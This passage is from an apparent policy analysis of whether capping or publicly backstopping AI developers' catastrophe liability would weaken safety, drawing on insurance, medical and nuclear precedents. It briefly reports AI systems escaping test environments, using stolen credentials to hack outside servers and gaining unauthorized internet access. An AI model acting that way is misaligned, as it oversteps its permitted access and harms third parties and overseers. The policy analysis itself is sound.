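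Both methods gave about the same result. Hospitals spent roughly 5 percent less on inpatients who could not sue, and did 22 percent less diagnostic testing on them. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients died or returned to hospital more often, but they did not consider the evidence conclusive. Military doctors are more likely than others to be salaried, and service members are healthier than most patients, so the effect might differ outside the military.

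AI developers might respond to liability in a similar way, by running tests and writing reports that would look good in court but barely reduce the danger. A cap would then save money and reduce safety only slightly. However, doctors already followed long-established standards of treatment, while frontier developers have none as settled. A hospital also has enough deaths and readmissions for a researcher to notice a change, whereas nobody could tell from a few years of records whether a test had made a one-in-a-thousand AI disaster less likely.

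### The chill on medical implants

The studies of pollution and medicine concern care, and the most useful evidence on activity level comes from a study of medical implants, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo 2019). In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Large chemical companies earned little from implants of any kind, so many stopped supplying implant makers.

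Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They excluded jaw and breast implants because patient demand for them might have fallen. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could buy from foreign suppliers. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant, and patenting recovered four to five years later.

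This supports the claim that protection from liability can bring an activity back. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they did not subtract the injuries those devices might have caused. They also mention AI as a field where large suppliers might withdraw in the same way, because the harm is hard to predict and many of the suppliers' business customers are small.

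DuPont could leave the implant market with little effect on its business. A frontier developer can't give up AI, but it can refuse certain customers. If it feared a lawsuit after a blackout, it might stop selling to power companies but keep selling to advertisers. A liability cap would then increase activity mostly in the riskiest uses, and might have much less effect on how many models the developer trains.

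Direct lawsuits against manufacturers have had a milder effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major case, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the category concerned. Applications in other categories did not fall, patenting did not slow, and applications in the affected category recovered soon after the case ended. Devices introduced during and after the litigation had fewer reports of deaths and injuries, which is roughly what supporters of liability hope for. But a liability cap for AI mainly concerns disasters that have not happened yet, so AI developers would mostly lack the past injuries that device makers learned from.

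### Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users

AI developers now face many ordinary lawsuits. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes suits claiming that ChatGPT drove people to self-harm and, in some cases, suicide. By June 2026, Florida had sued OpenAI, and the chatbot company Character.AI had settled (Stan 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Courts had also rejected the argument that Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, covers what a chatbot writes. In one week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

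Two AI companies changed their products after parents sued them. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls for ChatGPT the next month. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a year after a mother sued it over her son's death.

The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the lawsuits influenced the companies' safety decisions, especially at OpenAI. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded that both companies explain how they protected children, and in October California passed a law on companion chatbots. Bad publicity or concern for the victims could also have prompted the companies to act. No comparable group of developers escaped all this pressure, so nobody can study chatbots the way Akey and Appel studied chemical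 plants. The companies did act even though lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product during litigation, because the change can serve as evidence that the original was defective (Galasso and Luo 2024).

Even if the lawsuits did cause the changes, a backstop would leave nearly all of that pressure in place. A $1 billion judgment would fall well below a $15 billion retention, so the developer or its insurer would pay all of it. The response to chatbot suits is therefore evidence about losses below the retention, where a backstop creates no moral hazard.

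A cap on liability for AI disasters could still change which risks developers work to prevent. Suppose a company has one safety team, which can work either on protecting teenagers or on preventing a model from escaping its test environment. Lawsuits over harm to teenagers arrive every month and would cost as much as before. The cap would reduce only what the company would owe after a rare disaster, so a company that followed its lawyers' advice would move people from preventing escapes to protecting teenagers.

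### What companies and officials want from liability law

Companies lobby on liability, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over the Illinois bill, which shows that they notice it. But lobbying is better evidence of how much a liability cap is worth to companies than of how it would affect their safety precautions. A company can want lower legal costs without planning to spend less on safety, just as reactor owners defended their cap without admitting that it made them careless.

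Anthropic has asked Congress for direct regulation. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) describes a draft that would require developers to test their models and give independent evaluators access. The government could block a release if it found an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. That power would limit moral hazard under a backstop, because the regulator could stop a dangerous model even if the developer had little to lose.

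A bipartisan group of senators instead proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by AI agents.

The Trump administration took a similar view in early autumn 2026. Eastland reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks considered existing liability law more effective than new safety rules. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's AI task force told developers to report incidents at once and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences.

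Five weeks later, the same task force recommended the opposite approach. At a White House meeting on November 12, officials urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability over cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer. An administration official told Eastland that the old enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing important information.

It is reasonable to worry that liability discourages developers from reporting safety incidents. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has broken into another company's network. If it reports the break-in, it will pay a $100 million penalty. If it stays silent, it has a 30 percent chance of being found out and paying $200 million, for an expected cost of $60 million. A company that cares only about money will hide the incident, and its rivals will learn nothing from it. Waiving the penalty for companies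 that report promptly would make reporting less expensive than silence.

The November recommendation is much narrower than a liability cap because agencies can waive only their own penalties, not the claims of people who have been harmed. A waiver for reported incidents also rewards developers for reporting, whereas a cap would protect even a developer that had hidden every warning. The recommendation still shows that officials expect developers to respond to liability, and that they may do so partly by concealing problems. If a cap made developers more open about near misses, that would restore some of the care lost under the cap, but a condition in the backstop law could require the same reports without lowering developers' liability.

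### Races, reputations and fear

Liability is only one influence on a developer's safety decisions. Trout lists others: the race for market share, the cost of safety research that rivals can copy, a shared industry reputation, and overconfident founders. He judges that such distortions reduce care in frontier AI more than developers' inability to pay full damages does.

A liability cap has little effect on a developer's decision to delay a release if competition already makes the delay too expensive. Suppose a one-month delay for more testing would lower the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The delay is worth $400 million to a developer with $400 billion at stake, but $15 million if a cap limits its loss to $15 billion. If the delay would cost $2 billion in lost business, the developer releases the model on schedule with or without the cap. If it would cost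 $50 million, the developer delays without the cap but not with it. Fierce competition therefore reduces the number of delays that a cap could prevent. It has less effect on precautions that take money but no time, such as hiring more security staff, and a cap could still weaken those.

Concern for its reputation gives a developer a reason to be careful even when its liability is capped, but that reason is weak when a disaster would hurt the whole industry. Trout compares the danger to Three Mile Island, which damaged the reputation of nuclear power in general. If an AI disaster cost each of five developers $100 billion in lost business, the industry would lose $500 billion, but the developer responsible would consider only its own $100 billion loss when deciding how careful to be.

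Some leaders may fear the disaster itself. Two pauses in late 2026 suggest this fear, or something like it, can change what developers do. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. He added that no incident had prompted the delay.

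Anthropic's stated reasons for the pause do not rule out concern about liability. A company worried about lawsuits would have little to gain by saying so, and a public pause would help its defense if a later model did harm. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, and a disaster would have caused its new investors heavy losses.

Suppose that the six-week delay cost Anthropic $1.75 billion, or 0.1 percent of its value after its first day of trading. If its managers feared losing the whole company, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of ruin by 0.1 percentage points. If they feared only a $15 billion damages bill, it would have to lower the chance of that bill by almost 12 points. By this rough calculation, a developer that considered only capped damages would almost never pause for six weeks, but one whose leaders feared for the company or the world might do so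 under any liability law.

The size of the moral hazard depends on who runs the developer. Leaders who already fear a catastrophe would probably keep most of their precautions under a liability cap. Those who put its chance near zero take few precautions against it now, so they would have little to cut. The largest change would come from managers who see a disaster mainly as a legal and financial risk, and companies tend to acquire more such managers as they grow.

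### How much a developer might owe today

A cap removes liability only if the developer would have been liable without it. To win a negligence case, victims must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused their loss. Each step is uncertain for a large AI disaster.

Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that the law has not settled whether AI companies have any duty to secure their models against contributing to harm. If criminals used the model in the trillion-dollar cyberattack, the developer could argue that the criminals caused the damage. It could also argue that its own lapse made no difference because the criminals would otherwise have used a rival's model.

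Liability also depends on the type of loss. American courts generally refuse negligence claims from strangers who have lost only money, with no injury or damage to their property. A shop that couldn't take payments for three weeks would usually have no claim. Much of the damage in the trillion-dollar case is purely financial, so the developer might owe only a fraction of the total even if the victims proved everything else.

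After recent disclosures, a developer in a future legal case would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an AI system's escape. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI system had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta later reported that their models had also hacked outside organizations. Some legal experts said in *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* (Tucker, 2026) that criminal cases would be very hard to prove, because nothing suggests that the companies designed the models to hack. But Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, expected responsibility to depend on what the companies knew, and compared a developer to a tiger owner who left the cage unlocked.

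The care model shows how legal uncertainty changes the effect of a cap. Suppose, as before, that the trillion-dollar disaster would cost the developer $100 billion in lost business whatever the courts decide. If the victims win, the developer's total loss is $400 billion without a cap and $115 billion with a $15 billion cap. The last column of the table adds a rule that the developer pays the first $15 billion without proof of fault, as reactor owners do under nuclear law after a severe release.

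| Chance that victims win in court | Chance of disaster, no cap | Chance of disaster, cap alone | Chance of disaster, cap with certain payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.13% | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| 50% | 0.20% | 0.47% | 0.43% |
| 10% | 0.38% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| 1% | 0.49% | 0.50% | 0.43% |

If the victims are certain to win, the cap makes the disaster about three and a half times as likely. If they have a 10 percent chance of winning, the disaster becomes 28 percent more likely, and at 1 percent the increase is too small to matter. When their chance is below 5 percent, a cap with guaranteed payment makes the developer more careful than it is today, because a certain bill of $15 billion is worse than a slight risk of losing another $300 billion.

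Critics can answer that this is a reason to strengthen liability law rather than cap liability. Developers also have to guess what the law will be when a disaster happens, and judges or legislators might make it much stricter after seeing the damage. A cap would rule that out in advance, so its effect on how careful developers are today depends on how likely they think stricter liability is. The effect would be larger if the senators' proposal seemed likely to pass than if developers expected courts to keep disagreeing about duty and causation.

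## Whether the lack of insurance is holding frontier development back

Supporters of a backstop expect it to speed up AI development by making the technology insurable, and critics fear it would speed development up too much. Both assume that a lack of insurance is slowing development now. If it isn't, a backstop that only supplied the missing cover would produce little extra innovation or danger. A liability cap could still make developers less careful, whether or not they wanted insurance.

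### Businesses that use the models

Most evidence of an insurance shortage concerns businesses that use AI, not developers. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. One proposed by W.R. Berkley would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the insurer could refuse to pay if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI played a part. Specialist insurers sell AI cover, but they cap it at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

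Insurers have trouble pricing AI coverage because there is no typical claim. Losses so far range from 812 Canadian dollars, over an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurers also fear many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers can't afford a developer's mistake that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses."

CSIS argues that many businesses effectively can't do what they can't insure, and that AI adoption will slow if the exclusions spread. Its figures don't show that this has happened. A regulator's approval only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Most existing policies don't mention AI, and CSIS accepts that they generally cover it. Rosanes (2026) reported in September that this silence could lead to disputed claims (*Think-tank warns brokers against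 assuming AI is covered*).

One of the paper's exhibits also makes the lack of insurance look worse than it is. The table, from an insurance industry think tank called the Geneva Association, compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations, or 80 percent, as excluded. But a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. If every risk were fully covered under exactly one policy, the table would still show 98 exclusions. The gaps in coverage are the few risks that no policy covers.

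*The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) cites a McKinsey figure that 88 percent of organizations report using AI regularly. However, they adopted it while most of their insurance policies still covered AI risks without mentioning them, so the figure can't show what they would do without cover.

Law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted." They point to the silent cover in existing policies, and they expect AI-specific insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also want each type of liability considered separately, so that trouble in insuring one doesn't cast doubt on the rest. Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026) makes the same comparison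 with cyber insurance, but adds that insurers are still resolving some of the questions cyber insurance raised.

The argument from silent cover weakens each time an insurer adopts an exclusion. The comparison with cyber insurance is stronger, although CSIS says that market took about 20 years to mature. Businesses started using the internet without waiting for the market to mature or for insurers to cover the worst cases. Trout considers it almost certain that developers' existing policies, including cyber insurance, exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. A technology can evidently spread through the economy while its largest possible losses remain uninsured.

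### How much cover developers can buy

Developers' insurance cover is tiny compared with their possible losses. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, but one person told the Financial Times that the true figure was significantly lower, and everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the claims OpenAI might face, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Kalinich said that the market lacked "enough capacity" for companies that build models, PYMNTS reported.

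Trout's ceiling of about $20 billion is much higher because it describes what any company could buy, not what insurers have offered AI developers. He found that the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions. Some companies hold several policies, which brings their total cover to the low tens of billions at most.

American property and casualty insurers have far more money than that, about $1.1 trillion to absorb losses. But Trout estimates that they have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover in total, which they can do only because they don't expect to pay out on every policy at once. They therefore avoid staking too much on one customer. Even so, if Trout is right, OpenAI's cover could grow more than sixtyfold before reaching the private limit. His figure for that limit is a rough upper bound, and insurers might stop well short of it for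 a risk they can't price.

Developers have used their own money instead. OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and funds to insure itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported that OpenAI might draw on roughly $60 billion raised from investors. A captive sets money aside for claims, but its owner still bears the loss.

Anthropic's copyright settlement is the closest thing to a test of how a large, partly uninsured loss affects a developer. The company used its own funds to help pay the $1.5 billion. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) cites a court report that Anthropic paid a first installment of $450 million in August 2026, with the second due by September 2027 or soon after a qualifying funding event. The whole settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it shows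 that a developer can absorb an ordinary lawsuit without full insurance, but it provides little evidence about the effects of a disaster hundreds of times as large.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share offering, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. In it, the company warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

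This confirms that the cover is missing, but not that its absence has changed the company's plans. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in a 335-page filing. According to Sellers, Anthropic also disclosed that insuring its directors and officers had become more expensive, so the insurance market does affect its costs.

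Anthropic told investors that it might delay, restrict or cancel a release if its evaluations showed that the model needed more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position. It attributed its six-week training delay in November to security and alignment, not a lack of insurance. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* that the company also called for mandatory checks on AI.

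Investors could read the insurance warning and still valued the company at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. The warning may have lowered the price they paid somewhat, but it did not stop them from investing.

### Money raised and models released

If a shortage of insurance were seriously holding developers back, they should find it hard to raise money. Figures in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, suggest the opposite. The table lists them beside the insurance figures.

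| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported insurance for AI risks | Up to $0.3 billion |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion |
| Most cover one firm could buy, by Trout's estimate | $20 billion |
| Anthropic's cash on hand | $131 billion |
| Capital Anthropic had raised | $141 billion |
| Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power | About $800 billion |

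Anthropic's cash is more than six times the largest insurance program that Trout thinks any company could buy. Not all of that cash is spare, since Anthropic has promised to spend far more than that cash on computing power. But losing $20 billion would not ruin the company, so it has no urgent need to insure that amount.

The price of cover would have little effect on frontier development either. Trout assumes that insurers typically charge 2 to 3 percent of the amount covered each year. At that rate, $20 billion of cover would cost $400 million to $600 million a year, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Even at the 10 to 14 percent that AI Frontiers guessed for catastrophe bonds, the cost would be 3 to 4 percent of revenue. Anthropic would probably build its next model with or without such a policy.

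Developers have also kept releasing models. In the year after the Financial Times reported that insurers would not fully cover the developers, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and Claude Fable, and OpenAI released Astra. A shortage of computing power seems to hold developers back much more than a lack of insurance. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that without enough computing power Anthropic "cannot sell the intelligence," and Mowshowitz expects the company to need more than it has ordered.

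Insurance may still have an effect, because nobody knows how much more investors would have provided with catastrophe cover. The evidence also comes mostly from one exceptionally well-funded company. A start-up with $500 million in the bank could lose everything in a lawsuit that Anthropic would settle out of a week's revenue.

### Whether anyone has demanded catastrophe cover

In the industries that won public backstops, lenders or companies had refused to proceed without cover. Lenders held up construction after September 11, and private companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors without protection. No investor, lender or customer appears to have publicly made cover a condition of dealing with a frontier developer, though private contracts may contain such a condition.

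Lenders have less to fear from an AI disaster than from a terrorist bombing. A bombing can destroy the building that secures a mortgage, but a cyberattack by an AI model would probably leave the chips that secure a loan undamaged, and most of the loss would fall on third parties.

According to Trout, developers can hardly do business with large companies without ordinary insurance, namely general liability and cyber policies. Those policies cover small accidents fairly well but catastrophes very poorly.

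OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to pay if someone sues a customer for copyright infringement over their models' output. CSIS notes that these promises don't cover injuries or cyberattacks, for which developers typically limit what they owe a customer to a year's fees. Large companies report that they still buy on such terms, which they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few developers sell frontier models. Their acceptance may show a lack of bargaining power more than a lack of concern.

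The nuclear comparison is weak for a similar reason. In 1957, a utility could credibly refuse to build reactors until Congress acted, because it could keep burning coal and would lose little by waiting. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fall back on, and a developer that waited for insurance would lose customers to competitors that didn't.

### Fewer insured customers

Missing insurance could still slow developers indirectly if uninsured businesses bought less AI. CSIS says the next round of policy renewals could be the first in which AI exclusions are normal, so past AI sales are a poor guide to this effect.

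Businesses would probably drop some uses and keep others. A hospital that lost its cover might stop using a model to advise on treatment but still use it to write software. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of a developer's revenue comes from uses that could harm outsiders, and that a third of that revenue disappears as customers leave. The developer would lose 10 percent of its total revenue. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, which he considered disappointing. At that rate, Anthropic would make up a 10 percent loss in less than a month. Growth will slow eventually, but the loss would have to be much larger to change how many frontier models Anthropic builds. A company that sold only medical AI might not survive if its customers lost their cover.

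A backstop that starts paying at $20 billion could help the hospital only by changing what its insurer is willing to sell, because the hospital is worried about a malpractice claim of perhaps $5 million.

Suppose an insurer sells $5 million of AI cover to each of 10,000 businesses, and 1 percent of them make a full claim in a normal year. The insurer pays $500 million, which it can recover by charging each business a little over $50,000. But if all 10,000 use the same model and one flaw leads them all to make a full claim, the insurer owes $50 billion. The insurer could refuse to sell cover for fear of such a year, even though normal years are easy to insure.

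Public reinsurance could remove that fear if it began paying at a low enough level of losses. If the government paid only for losses above $20 billion, an insurer could still face a bill 40 times its normal yearly claims, unless an industry pool shared it. A program that began at $1 billion for each insurer would do far more to bring coverage back. It would increase developers' sales, and perhaps their spending on new models, without reducing what they owe to people their models harm.

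## Whether a public backstop weakens private insurers' monitoring

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to check how careful its client is. If the government takes over part of that loss, the insurer has less reason to check, and the developer may become less careful. This could happen even if the law left the developer's own liability unchanged. The size of the effect depends on how much monitoring insurers would otherwise do and on how large a loss must be before the government starts paying.

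### How an insurer can make a client safer

Besides inspecting clients and charging risky ones more, an insurer can pay claims only if the client has followed safety rules. It can also refuse cover, which stops a business from operating if law or contract requires it to be insured. Some insurers also fund research. Because safer cars mean fewer claims, American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid crashes. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) contrasts the institute with the proposed private verifiers for AI, who would have no claims to pay if they approved a dangerous model.

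Insurance also creates moral hazard, so Trout asks whether an insurer reduces risk by more than its cover increases it. Suppose an uninsured developer has a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident, and buying cover makes it careless enough to raise the chance to 1.5 percent. If the insurer's inspections then cut the chance to 0.8 percent, insurance has made the public safer, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. If they cut it only to 1.2 percent, the public is less safe than it would be without insurance.

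The studies he reviews give mixed evidence on whether insurance reduces risk. One found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. In another, drivers who let insurers track their driving became 30 percent safer. Pollution insurance seems to have done little to reduce frequent small releases, and may have increased them, but it reduced rare, serious ones such as leaks from storage tanks.

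Trout concludes that insurers do the most good with catastrophic risks, because companies tend to neglect these risks and insurers can't wait for claims before learning about them. Industry insiders told him that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. A backstop that starts too low would therefore remove insurers' stake in the risks they have most reason to monitor.

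### Where public money starts

Suppose that each year a developer has a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 billion loss, a 0.2 percent chance of a $20 billion loss and a 0.02 percent chance of a $500 billion loss. The expected annual losses are $20 million, $40 million and $100 million, or $160 million in total. Suppose also that regular inspections would cut each chance by a quarter. The table shows how much the inspections would save insurers at different attachment points.

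| Government starts to pay at | Insurers' expected yearly loss | Share of the total | What inspections save insurers each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, and insurers cover everything | $160 million | 100% | $40 million |
| $20 billion | $64 million | 40% | $16 million |
| $500 million | $11 million | 7% | $2.8 million |

If the inspections cost $10 million a year, insurers would pay for them when the attachment point is $20 billion but not when it is $500 million. Society would gain $40 million a year from the inspections in either case.

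The first row is unrealistic, because no group of insurers would cover a $500 billion loss. If Trout is right that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, a backstop starting there would leave insurers' expected loss unchanged at $64 million a year. A backstop starting at $500 million weakens monitoring if insurers would otherwise have covered the developer up to $20 billion, but they currently cover far less. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, which would make insurers' expected loss in this example less than $7 million a year.

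Even with a high attachment point, insurers would have too little reason to look for the worst dangers. Halving the chance of the $500 billion disaster would be worth $50 million a year to society, but it would save insurers only $2 million a year if they covered the first $20 billion, and $50,000 if they covered the first $500 million. Insurers with the $20 billion limit would save $10 million a year by halving the chance of the $1 billion accident. They would concentrate on ordinary accidents, so somebody else would have to check the precautions against the worst disasters.

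### Inspectors at nuclear plants

Nuclear insurers inspect plants closely even though they cover only the first $500 million of damage to the public. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, has a monopoly on this cover. Its nuclear engineers inspect and rate each site, and a poor rating adds a surcharge to the premium. According to Trout, the ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports. He relies heavily on John Gudgel's research on the partnership between government, insurers and power companies (*Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, 2023). ANI's engineers also work on new plants. In an interview with an ANI engineer, the broker Willis Towers Watson (2026) said insurers' engineering reviews quietly determine whether projects go ahead.

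Plant owners have a second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their own plants. NEIL is a mutual, owned by its policyholders, and insures only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an inspection body that the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO grades each plant, and NEIL uses the grades when it sets premiums. The economists Wolak and Taylor cite INPO's monitoring as one reason the nuclear industry managed risk better than finance did.

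It is hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to insurance. Three Mile Island happened even though ANI insured the plant. Jack Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that the accident made owners realize they were insuring one another through the industry pool. But Congress had created that pool in 1975, and Trout points out that the owners set up no effective body to police themselves until after the accident in 1979. INPO also relies on the federal regulator's power to revoke licenses, and it once forced out a plant owner's chief executive by leaking damaging information to the regulator.

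Trout also credits nuclear insurers with judging risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while the government estimated once in 20,000. The later accident record was closer to the insurers' figure. But Heyes's objection to inferring risk from premiums applies here too. Premiums include an extra charge for uncertainty, so insurers who had no idea of the odds and charged a lot for that uncertainty would seem just as accurate.

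The nuclear example may not apply to AI. A meltdown would destroy a plant that NEIL insures, so NEIL has a strong reason to inspect the plant regardless of where liability cover ends. An insurer of a developer's data centers would have no similar reason, because someone could use the developer's model to carry out a cyberattack without damaging the data centers.

### The terrorism program

Trout and colleagues contrast the nuclear scheme with the federal terrorism insurance program, which they call "a straight subsidy" and link to evidence of moral hazard. In 2019, Congress set the program's terms through the end of 2027, and the Senate voted in September 2026 to renew the program. Under the 2019 terms, the government can start paying once insured terrorism losses pass $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the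 covered types of insurance. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest, until the industry's total losses reach $100 billion.

An insurer with $1 billion of those premiums would have a deductible of $200 million. If it faced $1.2 billion of claims from an attack, it would pay $400 million and the government would pay $800 million. Past the deductible, each extra dollar of claims costs the insurer 20 cents.

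Insurers pay nothing for this protection in advance. After an attack, the Treasury can recover money through a surcharge on commercial policyholders. The think tank Resources for the Future (2017) found that the government would bear no cost until losses passed $60 billion, a figure that presumably allows for this recovery. The surcharge does not restore the incentive to be careful, because safe and risky policyholders pay the same rate.

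The evidence of moral hazard comes from Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011), in *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*. Using data on hundreds of companies, they compared American terrorism cover, which has a government backstop, with ordinary property cover, which does not. Insurers spread their risks much less widely in terrorism cover, as one would expect if they were counting on the government to pay when many clients suffered losses together. Michel-Kerjan and Raschky call this "tentative evidence for moral hazard."

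Their result concerns how insurers choose risks. It doesn't show that insurers inspected buildings less often or that owners hired fewer guards. Terrorists also favor a few large cities, so terrorism cover might be more concentrated even without a backstop. The study therefore supports the critics less than Trout and colleagues suggest.

Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80 percent of AI deployments. An insurer could easily end up with thousands of clients who depend on the same model, and a free backstop would give the insurer less reason to avoid that concentration.

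Free reinsurance may also make cover too cheap. Michel-Kerjan and Pedell (2006), in *How Does the Corporate World Cope with Mega-Terrorism?*, found that the average American company paid less than half as much as German companies for roughly comparable terrorism cover. They asked whether the American cover was drastically underpriced. If it was, companies had less to gain from precautions, since a 20 percent discount for better security saves half as much when the premium is halved.

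Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, argue that guarding one building well can send terrorists to a more vulnerable one, so subsidized terrorism insurance may be useful partly because it discourages such protection. Something similar could happen with AI misuse if criminals blocked by one developer's safeguards turned to another developer's model. But the argument doesn't apply to accidents, because preventing one model from escaping its test environment doesn't make another more likely to escape.

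### How much monitoring there is to lose

A backstop can weaken insurers' monitoring only if they do some, and law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are skeptical that they do much. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), as Trout recounts, they argue that competition discourages insurers from investing in safety. Once an insurer has paid to make a client safer, a rival can win that client with a lower premium. They also argue that a deductible doesn't count as a way for insurers to control moral hazard, since it is just an uninsured part of the loss. They accept that specialized insurers can do better, and ANI, with its engineers and monopoly, fits that exception.

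Cyber insurance is the skeptics' main example. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in 2025 that AI insurers are unlikely to price cover in ways that make developers safer, because cyber insurers had largely failed to do this for their clients. According to Trout's account of their work, insurers based premiums mostly on easily checked facts such as a client's size and industry. After some breaches, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. This lowered the client's risk of losing in court, but also its chances of learning how the attackers had got in.

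Cyber insurers still made money in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack. They paid about 32 cents in claims for each dollar of premium, while insurers typically aim for 40 to 60 cents. Trout takes this as a sign that they price the risk well overall. But profit is weak evidence that insurers improve safety, because an insurer can profit by charging enough and excluding the worst attacks, without preventing any.

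In January 2026 Trout replied that cyber insurers had improved. Many used to rely on annual questionnaires, but insurers now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses. They have also agreed on some basic requirements, such as two-factor authentication. Trout added that even crude premiums restrain a company's level of activity, because it pays more as it grows. But such premiums don't encourage the company to take more care, and the restraint is slight if cover costs a rich developer less than 1 percent of its revenue.

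Monitoring an AI developer could be harder than monitoring a reactor or an office network, since AI systems change quickly and fail in ways that nobody understands well, as Aashish Reddy notes in an essay on insurance and AI liability. Trout answers that inspectors can cheaply attack a working AI system to see how it fails, which they can't do with a nuclear plant. This works best for weaknesses that show up in a test, and less well for a disaster that depends on how thousands of copies of a model behave together.

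### Whether public money brings insurers in

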